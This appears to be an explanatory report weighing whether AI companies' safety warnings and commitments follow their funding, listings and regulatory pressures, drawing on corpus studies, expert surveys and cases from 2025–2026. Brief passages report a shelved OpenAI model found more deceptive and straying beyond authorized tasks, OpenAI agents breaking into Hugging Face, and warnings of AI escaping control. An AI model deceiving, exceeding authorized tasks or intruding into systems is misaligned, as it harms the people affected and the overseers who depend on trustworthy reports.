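# Do AI Companies' Safety Statements Follow Their Financial Incentives? Methods and Evidence

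## What AI companies say, who funds them, and what would count as a gap

Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems comes from the small group of companies that build them. These companies publish the results of their own safety tests, make promises about how they will handle dangerous systems, and sometimes warn that the technology could do enormous harm. They are also raising money on a scale new to start-ups, facing new laws, and competing to release better products. Researchers have tried to measure whether the companies' statements follow those pressures. Some classify the content of large collections of documents, some compare promises with conduct, and others study what companies say and how share prices move around particular dates.

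OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, are the two largest companies that do little besides AI. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees and led by Dario Amodei, makes a rival called Claude. Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build their own models, the trained systems behind products like ChatGPT. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia appear in this report mostly as investors and suppliers.

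### Three kinds of statement

Anything a company publishes about its own models, safety practices or plans is a self-report. A safety commitment is a self-report that binds the company, strongly or weakly, to some future practice. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it wrote that the money "is expected to advance our safety and interpretability research". Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model. This commitment is very weak because it names no sum or date. Most of the stronger commitments are in safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release.

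A capability claim is about what a company's models can do now or will soon be able to do. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called its new model Opus 4.6 "the world's leading model on GDPval-AA", a test of office work in finance, law and other fields. An outsider can check that claim by looking up the ranking, at least until the ranking changes, but many capability claims are vaguer.

A risk warning is a statement that AI, including the company's own, may cause serious harm. Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models, and Altman and Musk later backed the idea, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The call is a recommendation, but it implies a risk warning.

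One sentence can belong to more than one kind. A company that says its model could help a novice break into a power station is both giving a warning and claiming a capability. Statements about safety can also serve as a sales pitch. When Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion in September 2025, it listed "our focus on safety" among the reasons for its growth and said that safety work underpins the performance and reliability of its models.

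### Where the money comes from

AI companies pay for chips, data centres and electricity well before the revenue arrives. A company whose shares do not trade on an exchange usually raises the money in private rounds, selling new shares to chosen investors at an agreed price. That price implies a value for the whole company. In the round that OpenAI closed in March 2026, investors valued the company at $730 billion before their investment (the pre-money valuation) and committed $122 billion, bringing the value to $852 billion (the post-money valuation). News reports use both figures, so comparing companies requires checking which one is reported.

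The "committed" total also includes money promised conditionally. Amazon promised $50 billion of the $122 billion, $35 billion of it with conditions, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). According to regulatory filings reviewed by GeekWire, Amazon owed $15 billion by the end of March. It may pay the rest whenever it likes, but it must pay if OpenAI files for a public listing or reaches a milestone that the parties redacted from the published filing. Some reporters guessed that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. Altman suggested otherwise, telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

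Amazon is OpenAI's supplier as well as its shareholder. On the day Amazon invested, OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud computing over eight years. Google competes with Anthropic and also finances it. In April 2026 it invested $10 billion and promised another $30 billion if Anthropic hits performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). For a study of incentives, the conditions on these investments matter more than the totals, because they tie very large payments to particular events. In Amazon's case, outsiders cannot tell what one of those events is.

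Four big listed companies, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, doubled their combined capital spending to $450 billion in 2025. According to Semafor, they paid for the expansion out of profits in 2024, then increasingly with bonds and arrangements that kept the spending off their balance sheets, and by 2026 with new shares.

The remaining source of funding is the sale of shares to the general public. A company's first such sale is called an initial public offering (IPO), and in the United States the company must first file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can submit a draft confidentially and publish the filing later. Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) that Altman has ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, citing the work that safety requires. Anthropic and SpaceX both went ahead.

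The main dates of 2025 and 2026, with valuations post-money unless marked otherwise:

- 31 March 2025: OpenAI, in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), announced $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.
- 2 September 2025: Anthropic announced its $13 billion round, at $183 billion.
- 12 February 2026: Anthropic announced $30 billion at $380 billion.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). On 31 March OpenAI (2026) closed the same round at $122 billion.
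- 20–24 April 2026: Amazon put a further $5 billion into Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google's $10 billion came the same week.
- 28 May 2026: Anthropic announced $65 billion at $965 billion.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, a date that comes from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Alphabet said the same day that it would raise up to $80 billion by selling stock, as Axios reported in *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026).
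- 12 June 2026: SpaceX, by now the owner of xAI, finished its first day of trading after a $75 billion IPO, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026).
- 6 November 2026: OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, wrote Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. In September it had been seeking at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion pre-money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).
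- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading after an IPO that raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the close the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, by the figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Adding up these announcements counts some money twice. Anthropic's $65 billion in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The overlap also makes the funding dates ambiguous. A researcher testing whether a company changed its tone when the money came in has to choose among the day of the promise, the day the round closed, and the months of negotiation before either.

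### Laws and rivals

Lawmakers also put pressure on AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described the situation in Washington the day after Anthropic submitted its draft. President Trump had not yet issued an expected executive order that could require companies to show new models to government regulators before release. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had just proposed a tax on data centres. It is hard to predict how such proposals should affect a company's language, because a firm that fears regulation might play down the danger, or might play it up in the hope of helping to write the rules.

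Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so unlike most of its competitors, it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Axios suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

Pressure from rivals is more constant. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), Mills described companies that must keep offering better models to justify their valuations and must keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Companies also compete in what they tell investors. Axios noted in *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) that OpenAI sent its shareholders a letter in early April 2026 boasting that it had far more computing power than Anthropic.

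The three pressures tend to arrive together, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one of them. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 a week before it announced its February funding round. On Monday 1 June 2026, Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, Alphabet announced its share sale, and Sanders proposed the public fund. If Anthropic's tone had changed that week, any of the three events could have been the reason. Researchers use the word "confounder" for a third factor that affects both the statement and the incentive, which makes the two look linked even if neither affects the other.

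Securities law can have the same effect. Anthropic announced its draft in two short paragraphs under a rule that limits what a company may say about a planned offering. If a researcher found that the company boasted less that summer, the reason might have been its lawyers' caution.

### Three meanings of "gap"

People who complain of a gap between what AI companies say and what they do may have quite different things in mind.

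The simplest kind of gap is between what a company promises and what it does. To measure it, researchers turn each promise into an item that an outsider can check, then score the company's conduct against the list. This works only when a promise is specific enough to tell whether the company broke it. For example, nobody could score Anthropic's May sentence about advancing safety research without knowing what the company spent on that research before and after.

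A gap can also mean a difference between what a company tells one audience and what it tells another. OpenAI's long notice of its $122 billion round covers revenue, users, chips and a planned "superapp", but does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In September Altman told *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief that the company had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). OpenAI may be telling investors and the public different things, but the two statements were made more than five months apart, and the many events in between could also explain the difference. A corpus study is a better tool because it codes a defined set of documents by fixed rules, so a researcher can compare what a company told different audiences about the same subject in the same period. These rules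 make up the codebook, which has to cover ambiguous cases. For example, GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that co-led Anthropic's February round, published its own notice with almost the same sentence as Anthropic's about what the money would pay for. Coders need a rule for whether that counts as one statement or two, and which organization to attribute it to.

The remaining meaning of a gap is wording that changes when the incentive changes. The natural way to test for this is an event study, which compares what happens in a short window around dated events with what one would have expected without them. That expectation is hard to establish, as Anthropic's three funding notices show. In September 2025 the company credited its safety focus for part of its success and promised to "deepen our safety research". In February 2026 the word "safety" appeared only in a quotation from GIC's investment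 chief. In May safety research was back, first in the list of things the money would support. OpenAI also changed its wording, putting AGI in the title of its 2025 notice and leaving the term out of the notice for its $122 billion round a year later. Either pattern could reflect a financial motive or just different people writing the drafts, and there are too few documents to tell which.

### Sincerity and reliability

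A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it, and reliable if an outsider who acts on it will turn out to have been right to do so. People arguing about AI companies often confuse the two, usually by reasoning from someone's character. It isn't safe to conclude that a promise is good because the chief executive means it, or worthless because the chief executive is a cynic.

A company might promise to give outside testers thirty days with every new model before release, and its chief executive might mean it and keep the promise. But if a competitor released a stronger model on day nine and investors started calling, the same well-meaning chief executive might ship on day twelve. The promise would be just as sincere in this case, but a regulator who had relied on it would have made a mistake.

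Suppose instead that the chief executive thinks outside testing is just for show and made the promise only to win a large customer. The customer wrote the promise into the contract with a heavy penalty for breaking it, so the testers still get their thirty days. The promise is reliable but not sincere. Without the contract, the same chief executive would give the testers only a weekend, and the promise would be neither reliable nor sincere.

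Whether a warning is sincere is also separate from whether it is accurate. An executive may honestly expect a catastrophe within three years and be wrong, or may exaggerate their concern for effect and turn out to be right about the danger.

Sincerity is also hard to attribute to a company because its thousands of employees do not all believe the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since been invited to speak to current employees about AI safety, told Mills that the companies go through a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether they should stop. If the person who wrote a safety commitment believes it and the head of sales does not, it is unclear what it would mean to call the company sincere.

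Large investors rely on enforceable contracts rather than trust. Under the agreement that GeekWire examined, Amazon and OpenAI can each ask a court to make the other meet its obligations, and damages can be as high as the whole sum still unpaid. Anthropic's sentence about safety research, in a notice about $65 billion, gives outsiders no such remedy, though the company may have meant it sincerely.

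## The case that safety talk serves the companies' finances

Some critics think money explains most of what AI companies say about danger. The companies need enormous sums and keep building the technology they warn about, and outsiders cannot check most of what the companies say about their own models. On this view, people should read a company's risk warnings and safety commitments like any other corporate publicity, by asking what the company gains from them.

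The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a version of this case in June 2026, after Anthropic published an essay on slowing AI development. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted, Howard argued that the lab with the best model could keep the frontier (the most capable AI of the day) from advancing by letting everyone else use that model and not using it for its own frontier research. His advice to a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown was "you should ensure your org can't use it". Howard wrote that Anthropic was instead using its top model for frontier research and had said it would "sabotage others who try".

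Howard does not want a slowdown, so this complaint is only about consistency. It is a good one, because Anthropic was able to do what Howard described. But a company could refuse for reasons other than money, such as fear that a less careful rival would take the lead.

### Four alleged motives

People who dismiss safety talk as marketing may have any of four motives in mind.

Safety warnings can serve as advertising, since a warning about a model also implies to customers that it is powerful. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two months later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, according to Nolan's *Anthropic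 releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Tom's Hardware wondered whether Anthropic's warnings were "bluster". The blogger Scott Alexander is among those who reject the advertising explanation. A company that was truly worried might also hold a model back until it had better safeguards.

Another alleged motive is to keep lawmakers worried about human extinction so that they have less time for the harms AI already does. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) cite several critics who argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from misinformation, inequality and environmental damage. One of them, Rachel Coldicutt, has described how such talk borrows from myths and superhero stories to make the risk more dramatic.

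Critics also suspect large companies of wanting rules that shut out smaller rivals. A compulsory safety test may cost a start-up as much as it costs Google, but the start-up has far less money to pay for it. A large company could therefore gain by frightening lawmakers into regulating the whole industry. Lobbying records are better evidence of this than essays because they show what changes a company sought to actual bills.

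Finally, a company may describe its committees, tests and policies to reassure governments that they can let it regulate itself. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) cites Ferretti's argument that governments have left too much to self-regulation because companies persuaded them that only the companies know enough to do the job.

Critics rarely spell out what they would expect to see if they were right, but each motive implies a different pattern:

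| Alleged motive | Warnings | Audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More, about the company's own models | Customers and investors | Before launches and share sales |
| Distraction | More about future catastrophes, fewer about present harms | Press and lawmakers | After a scandal over a present harm |
| Shutting out rivals | More, along with requests for costly rules | Lawmakers | Before lawmakers settle a bill's terms |
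| Reassurance | Fewer, with more about safeguards | Lawmakers and regulators | Before a vote, or after an accident |

Some of these predictions contradict one another. Just before a legislature votes on compulsory safety tests, a company that wants to burden its rivals should sound more alarmed when it addresses legislators, while a company that wants to be left alone should sound calmer. Altman did some of both when he urged the US Congress to regulate AI and testified that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks". A critic could count that testimony as evidence for either motive.

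It is also hard for one warning to serve as both an advertisement and a distraction. A warning that helps to sell a model has to be about that model, but a warning that distracts from present harms works best if the danger is somewhere else, preferably in the future. The Mythos announcement was about an existing model and flaws in software that people were using at the time, so it would have advertised the model well but done little to distract from present harms.

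A company could plausibly have all four motives and act on different ones at different times. But anyone who believes this has to say in advance which motive applies when. Otherwise they can explain an increase in warnings as advertising and a decrease as reassurance, and nothing the company does will count against the theory.

### A study of 75 company documents

De, Lima and Zou looked at how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They chose the three companies using chatbot market share data, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses. They used Google to search each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company, excluding duplicates, broken pages, marketing, irrelevant technical updates and anything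 by outside authors. By July 2025, they had collected 38 updates on policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and shifts burdens onto others. De read a random selection of the documents and drafted a codebook, which Lima helped revise. Both then independently coded five more documents per company and refined the codebook again. They repeated this step before De coded the whole collection alone. Further rounds of reading covered metaphors, other ways of framing the subject, and what the companies had left out.

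Their main finding depends on a distinction between responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, and accountability, an obligation to explain and justify past harm. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and spread it among many parties. OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", Anthropic invited researchers and policy experts to help, and Google asked governments and civil society for guidance and gave its users a list of prohibited uses.

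De and colleagues found that the companies did not make clear who would face consequences when something went wrong. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and to do so only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. Anthropic wanted any regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

This supports the reassurance story better than the others. De and colleagues concluded that the companies present themselves as diligent stewards while limiting outside oversight. The distraction story has less support, since the companies mentioned bias and misinformation alongside bioweapons and loss of control. But De and colleagues did not measure how much space each danger received, so a milder version of that story could still be true.

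The study cannot show why the companies write this way. All four motives predict that a company's language will change around certain events, but De and colleagues analyzed a single collection of documents and did not compare those from before and after such events. The predictions also depend on the audience, and the researchers say they cannot be certain whom the documents were for. They also excluded marketing pages, where advertising would be easiest to find.

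De and colleagues had no comparison group either. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would probably also write that safety needs everyone's help, and its lawyers would still stop it from volunteering to pay for accidents. The researchers describe their method as interpretive and do not claim to have tested the companies' motives. They call for studies that follow the companies' language over time, alongside regulation and market pressure.

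### Predicted dates and visions of the future

Critics also argue that the dates executives give for human-level AI follow the funding cycle, always near enough to justify the next investment but too far away for anyone to check.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how safety talk could serve AI companies' finances. Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived and is often followed by disappointment. "Deep hype" lasts longer because it promises to transform civilization at some undefined point in the future, which makes the promise "difficult, if not impossible, to verify in the present". Uncertainty about timing is one of several kinds that keep investors interested. The theory gives a large role to venture capital, which funds young companies that have no immediate profits but might grow enormously. When investors back projects that claim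 to protect humanity's future, they can "frame extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty rather than a gamble".

Belsunces Gonçalves asserts the link between hype and funding but does not measure it, calling the work a "theoretical paper" and drawing on a selection of statements by AI leaders. To test whether executives' AGI forecasts follow fundraising, a researcher would have to collect every dated forecast they made and check whether they predicted AGI would arrive sooner in the months before a funding round than in other months. The researcher would also need forecasts from people with no financial stake in AI. If those forecasts shifted at the same time, progress in AI would be the more likely explanation.

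One forecast from OpenAI shows why single examples don't settle much. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028. They published this on 8 June 2026, the day news of OpenAI's confidential IPO filing came out, as a critic of the funding cycle would expect. But the forecast was for a date less than two years away, which is hardly an undefined future, although "may" and "significant" leave the company some room.

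Barkett studied the companies' visions of the future in two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but then prophesies, and each treats the arrival of AGI as the natural next step in history. Both concede real risks but fit them into an optimistic story. Both make their companies seem essential to a good outcome without presenting them as businesses.

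Barkett considers the financial explanation, in which "the rhetoric of inevitability maintains valuation, and the humanitarian framing manages regulatory risk", and calls it "not wrong" but incomplete. The explanation assumes that the companies' interests exist before the essays do. In Barkett's view, the essays help create the role of humanity's trusted steward, which the companies then have an interest in keeping, and this can happen without anyone being cynical.

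Barkett argues that the cause is deeper than strategy because two competitors with good reasons to sound different ended up sounding alike. This is weak evidence against the financial explanation, since two companies that need the same kind of investor would have the same reasons to write this way. Barkett accepts that shared market pressures may be part of the answer. Essays by AI scientists who have no company to fund would make a useful comparison.

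### The fortnight in June 2026

The best-known example of the alleged pattern comes from early June 2026. On 11 June, Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had spent the past fortnight warning that AI was advancing too fast, while also releasing their most powerful models yet and filing confidentially to go public.

Public sources confirm the filings and the warnings. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft S-1 on 1 June, four days after its $65 billion funding round. Its essay *When AI builds itself* is undated, but Scientific American dates it to 4 June. OpenAI's filing became public on 8 June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and OpenAI's page gives the same date for Altman and Pachocki's essay.

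The claim about models is only half right. Anthropic did release Fable 5 on 9 June. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With Major Gains in Agentic Coding and Computer Use* (2026) shows that OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.5, had come out on 23 April. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor on 26 June. Neither date falls within the fortnight. A window of about nine weeks would include both OpenAI launches, but in 2026 almost any nine weeks would have contained a launch, a warning and some financial news from a leading AI company.

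Stan also described the two essays as calls for a global slowdown, which overstates them. Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and argued that a pause by one lab would mostly change who was in front. Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organization that could slow development "when needed". In the same essay, they listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals.

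Neither company proposed to stop anything that June, so releasing a model did not break a promise. The conditions also meant that the promises required very little of the companies. Anthropic would not have to pause until several rivals in several countries had agreed to do the same and someone had found a way to check on them all.

Whatever its purpose, Anthropic's essay would have interested investors. It warned that humans could lose control of AI systems that build their own successors, and supported the warning with figures on how good Claude had become. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a test of speeding up a small AI training program, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make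 it four times faster. But Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. An advertiser might include such a caveat to seem honest, but the simple theory that the company exaggerates to raise money doesn't predict it.

The order of events is also ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic was urging a pause just as it prepared to go public. If the warning was meant as advertising, it should have come before Anthropic raised money. It came a week after the funding round and three days after the draft S-1, but more than five months before the public could buy shares. Companies have many financial events, and a critic can usually find one that follows a warning, so a proper test has to compare the weeks around these events with ordinary weeks.

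By September, OpenAI's Altman was calling a stock market debut "ill-advised" while Anthropic pursued a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. OpenAI's decision not to go public looks like evidence against the idea that safety talk prepares investors for a share sale. But OpenAI was still raising money privately, and it reportedly raised less than it had sought, at a lower valuation. A company that doubted it would get its price on the stock market might also prefer to give safety as its reason for waiting. To tell whether OpenAI waited because of safety or price, an outsider would need to know what price it expected its shares to fetch.

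## The case that the warnings are sincere

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argued that the claims that AI companies' warnings are meant to advertise, distract or shut out rivals are "clearly false". He pointed out that AI experts outside the big companies, many of whom have nothing to sell, are just as worried as those inside, and that some company leaders gave the same warnings years before they had companies that could profit from them. He also argued that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". He does not discuss the reassurance motive, and an executive who fears AI might still try to calm a regulator.

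### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics. Alexander reports that over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%. On these figures, his fears are not unusual in his field.

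The group AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, between 37.8% and 51.4% of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The surveyors asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 answers to the wording Alexander quotes had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. So either the median at least doubled in a year, or Alexander's figure comes from a different version of the question.

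Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author blamed misunderstandings for the survey's poor reputation among some people and conceded that one earlier write-up had been terse. Who chooses to answer could also skew the results. When researchers put nearly the same question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the average answer before the event was 50.5%. If worried researchers are more likely than others to fill in a survey about AI's future, its results will be too pessimistic, though this effect is probably much smaller than it was at the Harvard event.

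Experts don't all agree about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who are already worried seek them out. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

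Alexander also mentions the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. If fear helped sell AI, LeCun would have a financial reason to encourage it, as would other executives who have dismissed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that the technology was no different from a microwave oven.

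This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about why they repeat it, because they can profit from a warning whether or not it is true. To show that outsiders are *just as* worried as insiders, Alexander would also need a comparable figure for company staff.

### Warnings from before the companies

Amodei was discussing the risks of AI by October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a debate that month between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky (one of the earliest writers to warn about superhuman AI) and others about how to stop a superhuman AI from destroying humanity. This is consistent with Amodei's own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which says he trained as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014, and was working on its risks by 2016.

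In a July 2017 podcast interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried that companies would race to build AI and neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an argument, but if it is right, Amodei was backing something like his 2026 plan when a colleague could see no commercial use for it.

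Altman was just as stark in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction, and in 2026 he was warning again. Altman may have changed his mind as he learned more about the technology, but OpenAI had also acquired investors, lawyers and regulators in the meantime. The 2015 post can establish at most that he did not make up the worry for OpenAI's benefit. It cannot show how much any of those groups influence the wording now.

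Early belief also doesn't rule out an indirect financial explanation, because investors choose whom to fund. If ten people want to start an AI company and only one thinks that AI could transform or destroy the world, an investor looking for an enormous return may well prefer that founder, who has the greatest ambitions. The founder would be sincere, but the public would hear so many warnings partly because investors had funded the sort of person who gives them.

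Belief can also help with hiring. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He thinks this is good because rivals then copy the practice to compete for staff. The hiring advantage also makes a reputation for caution worth money to Anthropic.

### Leaving, and what it cost

Some employees have given up a great deal to issue the same warnings from outside the companies. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its shares began trading, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars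 in equity. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

These departures are hard to explain as advertising. People who had worked at the companies risked their own money and kept warning the public, so at least some of the fear inside the companies is real.

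The resignations are weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. Coxon believed the danger was real and concluded that Anthropic was making it worse. A reader could fairly take that both as support for Amodei's warnings and as evidence against his conduct.

### Would the plots pay?

Alexander's remaining argument is that frightening people is a very bad way for a company to get rich. Warnings of extinction invite regulation and give opponents something to quote in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits cited the leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Amodei published another long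 essay on the risks 18 days later, which suggests that giving plaintiffs less material was not his main concern.

But companies could have issued the warnings for financial gain even if the warnings ended up hurting them. It is also not yet obvious that they did. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and still held its record share sale a week after the nonprofits sued. Disclosing a danger can also protect a seller from later complaints that it hid the danger.

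The plot to shut out rivals is harder to dismiss as stupid. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, because the government would force competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf still thinks Amodei believes what he says. But a sincere person can easily persuade himself that what is good for his company is good for the world, so Amodei's sincerity does not answer the charge that he has done this.

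### Refusing the Pentagon

If a company's words can be both sincere and profitable, its costly actions should be better evidence of sincerity. Economists have developed this idea into the theory of costly signals. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The company would not agree to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" to national security.

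Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reported that the company told prospective shareholders the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

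Anthropic has kept up its fight with the government for months after learning how harshly the government would respond, which is difficult to explain as publicity. One could argue that it took its position to improve its reputation among its staff and among customers who dislike surveillance, and it may have misjudged the government's response at first. Investors also continued to back the company, and its largest private funding round came three months after the ban.

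However, the dispute is about what governments may do with AI, not about AI escaping human control. A company could care deeply about surveillance while privately thinking that talk of extinction is nonsense. The refusal makes Anthropic's general claim to have principles more believable, but it is only indirect evidence that its warnings are sincere.

### Two delays at OpenAI

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that looked expensive. One was to postpone its stock market listing, possibly because of safety, price or both. The delay also postponed the day when Amazon would owe OpenAI the rest of its conditional $35 billion, unless the confidential draft in June already counted as a filing.

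OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

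Here OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision. Few businesses want to pay for an assistant that misleads them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by mid-November, so the gap was short. The decision does suggest that somebody at OpenAI could act on a bad test result, but it would be stronger evidence if the model had been safe enough for customers and worrying only in the long run.

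Karpf's view of the two chief executives shows how hard it is to infer belief from a single act. Altman delayed going public and Amodei, Karpf wrote, was "not worried enough to delay", yet Karpf trusted Amodei's sincerity and not Altman's.

### What Amodei asked for and what Anthropic did alone

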